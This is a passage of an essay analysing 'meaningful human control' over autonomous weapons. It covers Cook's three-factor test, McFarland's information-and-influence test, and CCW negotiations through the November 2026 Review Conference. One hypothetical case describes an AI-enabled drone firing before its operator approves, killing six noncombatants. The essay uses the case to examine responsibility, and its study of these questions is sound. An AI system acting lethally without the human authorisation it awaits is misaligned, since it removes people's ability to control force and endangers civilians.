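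Wood's more interesting claim concerns software that recommends targets to people. An analyst who approves every recommendation is in the loop, but if the analyst defers to the machine, Wood argues, "humans are not meaningfully controlling anything". He calls this "will-offloading", in contrast to "will-extending" systems, which carry out what a person has already decided. On this view, a commander who carefully limits an autonomous weapon may have more control than an analyst who defers to targeting software.

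That is a problem for any scheme that classifies weapons by who makes the final choice, including the five levels, since an inattentive person at L2 or L3 may contribute very little. Amoroso and Tamburrini are aware of it, and want weapons whose recommendations operators can understand and training that teaches operators where the machine is likely to fail.

In *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025), Wood similarly argues that the legal duty to distinguish civilians from combatants limits when and where armies may use autonomous weapons, but cannot support a blanket ban on existing or near-future ones.

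### Cook's three-factor test

In *Taming Killer Robots*, Cook (2019), a US Air Force lawyer, does not consider autonomous weapons inherently illegal. But he thinks they differ enough from earlier weapons to need an additional standard, which he says should be meaningful human control. He warns that without further refinement the concept is "useless, and potentially harmful", because states could adopt the phrase, believe they have dealt with the problem and then make bad policy.

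A precise definition can also be a bad one. Cook cites a 2014 proposal from ICRAC that would require a commander to have full awareness of the target area and a means of rapidly aborting the attack. Drawing on the defence analysts Paul Scharre and Michael Horowitz, he objects that people have fought without such awareness since at least the catapult, and that a catapult's stone could not be stopped after launch.

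His own test has three factors. *Time* is the longest period that could pass between the operator losing the ability to abort or divert the weapon and the weapon striking a target. *Geography* covers the size of the area where it may strike and what is in that area. *Discernment* is how well the weapon can tell targets apart and how much it must establish before it attacks. Reviewers assess the factors together, so a weapon that does badly on one must do well on the others. Cook tries the test on three systems:

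| System | Time | Geography | Discernment | Cook's assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-personnel landmine | Virtually unlimited | Depends on placement | Very low | Likely to fail, unless used only where there are no civilians and removed in time |
| AMRAAM, an air-to-air missile | A few minutes | Within about 100 km of launch, high in the air | Tracks a designated target | Scores much higher than the landmine |
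| ACTUV, a US project for an unmanned submarine hunter | Up to 90 days | Possibly vast areas of ocean | Unknown, presumably narrow target criteria | Probably in between |

Regular contact with an operator, a smaller patrol area or narrower target criteria would improve the submarine hunter's result.

Cook doesn't score Harpy, but the test is easy to apply to it. He says Harpy can search for up to two and a half hours. It detects a radar signal but presumably not a clinic next to the radar. Harpy would score fairly well over an empty desert and badly over a city, so the test captures a difference that McFarland's general claim about control leaves out.

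The test has no passing score, though. Two governments could score the same vessel differently and both claim to have followed the test, and a manufacturer confident in its sensors could argue that they make up for months without supervision. The three factors also mostly measure how likely a weapon is to hit something its user did not foresee. They do not address the objection that machines should not kill people, even when those people are the intended targets.

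Cook expects complaints about the grey area and accepts that states would exploit it. He answers that proportionality is equally vague, and that lawyers and judges worldwide are used to weighing several factors at once.

### How the law of war handles open terms

The comparison with existing law is somewhat persuasive. If open wording such as "feasible" or "excessive" disqualified a rule, it would disqualify Article 57, which McFarland's own account of control depends on. This weakens any general objection he makes to vagueness.

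However, a vague term is different from an ambiguous one. The CCW's protocol on incendiary weapons defines feasible precautions as those that are "practicable or practically possible" in the circumstances. People can disagree about how to apply this vague definition, but they are all asking what the attacker could have done. "Meaningful human control" is ambiguous because one speaker may use it to ask whether the weapon will behave as intended and another to ask whether a person chose the target. Years of practice can narrow a vague term, but states have to choose between the meanings of an ambiguous one.

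Proposals to specify what meaningful human control requires have reduced the concept's vagueness more than its critics tend to acknowledge. Roff and Moyes warn that commanders become less able to predict outcomes as a weapon covers a wider area, operates for longer or enters a more complex environment. Cook considers much the same factors, and Amoroso and Tamburrini's rules depend heavily on the setting and on whether a weapon loiters. These writers largely agree on which factors matter, though they disagree about thresholds and the default level of control.

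A ban needs more than that, because a manufacturer has to know beforehand which designs are illegal. The proportionality rule doesn't have to meet this requirement, since it applies to attacks and not to types of weapon. UNIDIR's example of "unnecessary suffering" is a closer precedent, because that prohibition does apply to weapons. But when states wanted to stop blinding laser weapons, they wrote a separate protocol in 1995 that describes the prohibited weapons.

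States could do something similar. Amoroso and Tamburrini propose a treaty that begins with a general requirement of meaningful human control and spells out its content in separate parts on use, training and design. The general requirement could stay fairly vague, because the detailed provisions would contain the actual prohibitions. Each provision would need its own justification. For example, a rule against machines targeting people could rest on dignity, while a time limit on loitering weapons would rest on what a commander can foresee at launch.

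## What should a rule require of people, according to McFarland and to states in Geneva?

McFarland's own proposal starts with the duties people already have when they attack. In his 2022 journal article *Minimum levels of human intervention in autonomous attacks*, he notes that no IHL treaty or customary rule mentions autonomous weapons, and that the law contains very little about how people must control weapons of any kind. The law therefore sets no fixed amount of *human intervention*, by which he means direct operation of a weapon, such as assessing a target, aiming and pulling a trigger. He distinguishes this from the wider control that armed forces exercise through legal reviews, training, rules of engagement and the vetting of targets.

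He does infer one limit. People must be able to intervene enough to meet whatever obligations they normally bear in the operation.

### Information and influence

McFarland divides this ability into two parts. The people responsible need enough information about the attack and about how the weapon is behaving and interacting with its targets and surroundings. They also need enough influence over the weapon to change what it does when circumstances change.

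The duty to cancel an attack shows why a commander needs both information and the ability to recall the weapon. If a school bus turns onto a road where a weapon is searching for armoured vehicles, the commander has to know about the bus to have a reason to cancel, and has to be able to recall the weapon to act on that knowledge. If the weapon is searching an empty stretch of sea for half an hour, the commander may be able to rule out such surprises beforehand, and then needs less of both.

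McFarland admits that it is harder to say how much is enough. Some treaty provisions suggest a very high standard, but in practice states tolerate missiles that nobody can steer after launch and mines that lie unattended for long periods. He suggests treating the requirement as risk management. A soldier with a manual weapon complies with the law mainly by operating it properly. When the weapon is autonomous, its control system "plays the role of 'operator' to some extent", and the responsible person has to watch for and respond to developments that would unacceptably raise the risk of a violation. McFarland concedes more to his critics here than in his 2018 post, where he treated the computer purely as the operator's instrument.

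Many of these risks also exist with manual weapons, but McFarland names three that are specific to autonomous ones: the behaviour of complex control software, the tendency of automated systems to fail in situations their developers did not prepare them for, and "runaway failure", which can happen if nobody can intervene. Other soldiers can shout at a gunner who has mistaken a lorry for a tank, but a weapon whose software makes the same mistake may go on firing at lorries until it runs out of ammunition.

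The test's weak point is the word "unacceptably", because McFarland lists factors to consider in his summary but gives no level of risk at which an army must hold back. Two armies could therefore apply the test to the same weapon and disagree. The test also depends on what the law demands. If states came to accept operations that last very long or cover a very wide area as single attacks, as Roff and Moyes fear, commanders would need less information and influence to comply.

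The Australian government funded the research through Trusted Autonomous Systems, a defence research centre. This funding is a reason to read the argument carefully. However, the test would also bind Australia's forces, and McFarland states that the views are his own.

### A drone that fires while its operator deliberates

Lena Trabucco, a specialist in AI and international law, describes a hypothetical case in an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point. A Reaper drone with AI software detects enemy forces in a vehicle in a remote place and predicts that the vehicle will enter a residential area in fifteen seconds. It sends its operators a request to authorise a strike. With three seconds left, the operator is still deciding whether to approve it. The drone fires with one second left, and six noncombatants die.

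Trabucco argues that it is a mistake to ask only whether this operator had meaningful human control. The developers who designed the system and the campaign planner who authorised it to strike in remote areas both made decisions that affected the outcome.

McFarland's test can be applied to several people at once, because it depends on what duty each of them had and whether they could meet it. The operator had some influence, since a refusal would presumably have stopped the strike. But fifteen seconds may be too short to find out who is in or near a vehicle, and the drone fired without an answer. An operator who kept checking past that limit would lose the power to prevent the strike. If the operator was responsible for verifying the target, the arrangement fails the test.

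The planner's position is less clear. Authorising the drone might have been lawful if the planner had good reason to think that vehicles in the area carried only fighters and that the software could recognise them. The law judges attackers by what they could expect at the time, so the six deaths alone do not show whether the decision was lawful. Still, the planner should have been cautious, because people live close enough for the vehicle to reach them in seconds.

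An obvious remedy is to have the drone fire only if somebody approves, though some targets would then escape. The same setting could be fatal on a ship under missile attack, where it may be better for the gun to fire unless somebody objects. McFarland's approach allows for this difference, but a rule requiring approval for every strike does not.

Trabucco also raises a problem with the information half of the test. An operator told that a target is 95 per cent likely to be an enemy may decide differently from one told there is a one-in-twenty chance it is not, although the two mean the same thing. Supervisors may also have to watch an idle system for hours and then follow events faster than they can think. So an operator may have all the relevant data and still be unable to use it. Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) similarly treats users' practical understanding of a weapon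 as a key component of meaningful human control.

### The search for wording in Geneva

In 2019 states in the GGE agreed on eleven guiding principles, which were annexed to a report. Under one of them, people must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons because they cannot transfer accountability to machines. The principle does not specify what those people must be able to do during an attack. In 2023 the group concluded more specifically that states should limit the types of targets autonomous weapons engage and the duration and scope of their operations, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems adopts 2023 report*.

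The United States objected to "meaningful human control" as a standard. It argued that such an ambiguous term would further obscure the challenges these weapons pose, according to a summary of an article by Major Matthew Miller (not the philosopher Miller mentioned earlier) in the *Journal of National Security Law & Policy*. Trabucco notes that American policy refers to human judgment instead, and she blames disagreements over terminology for a stalemate on putting meaningful human control into practice.

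From 2024 the group, under the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, worked on a "rolling text", a draft of possible elements of an agreement. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* reports that the November 2024 version included a ban on using systems that operate without "context-appropriate human control and judgement". This provision came close to making the first step of the ban advocates' argument a legal rule. Article 36 (2024) had already treated a similar phrase in an earlier draft as equivalent to meaningful human control.

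The ban was gone from the GGE's *Rolling text* (2025) of 18 December 2025. Under its main clause on the subject, "context-appropriate human judgement and control is needed" so that the way people use these weapons, and the results, comply with international law and especially IHL. The draft still prohibits weapons that nobody could use lawfully, and any use whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit as IHL requires. But human control now appears as a means of obeying the law, which is the first of the two senses that McFarland's reasoning separates. A list of measures follows, which states "should" take. Several resemble parts of his test:

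| McFarland's test | Closest measures in the December 2025 draft | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Enough information about the attack and the weapon | A human assesses the legal obligations, users can anticipate the effects, and testing and training reveal the weapon's limits | The draft adds "due regard for ethical considerations" |
| Enough influence over the weapon's behaviour | The weapon cannot significantly change its mission parameters without human intervention, and people can deactivate it in time or it can disable itself | A self-destruct mechanism may be enough even if nobody can recall the weapon |
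| Management of risks such as runaway failure | Limits on target types, duration, area and number of engagements | The draft names specific limits, while McFarland names risks to weigh |

These similarities are not evidence that McFarland influenced the draft. Neither the draft nor the statements discussed here cite him, and he and the diplomats were working from the same law, especially Article 57.

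Human Rights Watch complained in its *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) that the December draft no longer required effects to be "adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable" to those responsible. It argued that control could not be meaningful without these qualities. The chair's draft report of July 2026 again included a similar requirement, which the ICRC welcomed in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026).

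### Is a judgement before launch enough?

At the group's last session, from 31 August to 4 September 2026, the chair proposed changing "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgement". Delegates disagreed about the change, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript. Israel welcomed it because the old phrase could suggest that people must control a weapon continuously. Britain argued that human mechanisms are only one part of the controls an armed force needs. Pakistan replied that if only the judgement is explicitly human, somebody could read the clause as letting a machine control itself.

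McFarland holds that software is always a means of human control. If he is right, deleting "human" before "control" changes nothing. But the philosopher Miller argues that a machine can be a controller in its own right, in which case the deletion would allow a machine's control to satisfy the rule.

The delegates also disagreed about timing. Under the chair's proposal, people could exercise control "directly or indirectly", provided they determined from the attack's anticipated effects that using the weapon would comply with IHL. Norway feared that, under this wording, a determination before activation would always be enough, although Article 57 requires attackers to reassess when circumstances change. Norway built on an Irish proposal and wanted people to "retain the capacity to give effect to such judgments" while the weapon operates. Pakistan argued that a commander might otherwise satisfy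 the clause with an honest judgement beforehand, even if people had little or no power to restrain the weapon afterwards. In McFarland's terms, the chair's wording covered information, and Norway and Pakistan wanted influence as well.

Singapore doubted that this was feasible. An air-defence weapon may have only seconds to stop an incoming threat, too little time for a person to intervene meaningfully. Norway answered that its wording did not demand constant control, because people would need to be able to act on a judgement only when the law required them to make one. This is a good answer, and McFarland could accept it because his test also ties the power to intervene to a legal duty.

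Israel objected to the determination, saying that IHL does not require one. It proposed dropping it and keeping only the condition that the weapon's use will comply with IHL. Unlike that condition, McFarland's test requires an identifiable person who is able to meet the duty. Lawful results alone would not show that such a person existed.

The ICRC's position was closer to McFarland's than its support for new restrictions might suggest. It told the same session that IHL does not necessarily require direct human control over a weapon, but does require people to control the weapon's effects in a specific attack. It still treated the draft's measures as a minimum, while Israel saw them as practical tools for particular circumstances. The ICRC, Norway and Nigeria also wanted the chair to restore a limit on the number of engagements. Norway explained that a weapon would then need some kind of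 reauthorisation to continue attacking. Such a limit would cap the damage from a runaway failure even if nobody noticed the failure in time.

The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September. The following week the chair told a preparatory meeting for the CCW's Review Conference that the report included a requirement of control and human judgement to ensure compliance with the law. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, another automatic transcript, also records complaints. Austria said that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute. France said the report lacked, among other things, limits on a weapon's ability to change its own mission parameters, and Panama said it lacked practical guidance on how to apply human judgement and control. Before the adoption, in a session that the United Nations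 also transcribed, Turkey had stated for the record that the phrase about control and human judgement set no legal standard beyond existing IHL.

### The November 2026 Review Conference

The report left the most contentious decision, whether states should now negotiate a binding treaty, to the Review Conference, a meeting of the CCW's 128 parties in Geneva in November 2026. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's text. Austria, Switzerland and South Africa all asked for a negotiating mandate in September. Halfway through the conference, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

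The United States and Russia, among others, opposed new binding rules because they considered existing law sufficient, according to a Reuters report that ThePrint carried in March. Russia still told the preparatory meeting that human control was important for complying with IHL, but said states should choose its forms and methods themselves. The United States praised the new paragraphs on control and human judgement and asked for several more years of expert work.

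The conference ended in the early hours of Saturday 21 November. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reproduces two accounts of the result. The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the talks, announced a mandate to begin drafting an instrument to regulate these weapons and called it a significant step forward. The news service Swissinfo emphasised that the talks had produced no specific mandate to negotiate a legally binding ban, which the United States and others had opposed. Stop Killer Robots called the outcome disappointing and the lowest common denominator.

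States can therefore begin drafting without committing to make the result legally binding. The United States and Russia have not had to drop their objection to binding rules, and either can still block them because decisions require consensus.

The phrase "meaningful human control" is still used outside the draft. On 18 November, during the conference, the ICRC warned that states must act to preserve "meaningful human control over the use of force". In *ICRC president*, a statement to the UN Security Council three days after the conference ended, Mirjana Spoljaric (2026) used the simpler "human control" and insisted that no weapon should put the conduct of hostilities beyond its limits.

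The organisations' more specific demands rely less on the phrase. In its 1 September statement, *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), Human Rights Watch urged states to adopt the draft and strengthen it later. It wanted the word "human" to qualify both "judgment" and "control", and called for a prohibition on autonomous weapons that target people.

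In its August paper, the ICRC also asks for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, and for a rule restricting autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and missiles. Without that rule, a weapon could strike a civilian bus that had carried soldiers for a time but had since returned to civilian use. The ICRC defends the ban on targeting people mainly on legal and practical grounds. It can hardly imagine realistic combat in which weapons that target people would not pose a significant risk to civilians and to wounded or surrendering soldiers, and it fears that police forces or criminals would acquire them.

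The ICRC's wording would prohibit autonomous weapons that people trigger by their "presence, proximity or contact", or whose target profile represents a person. A manufacturer could check most designs against that description without first defining "control".
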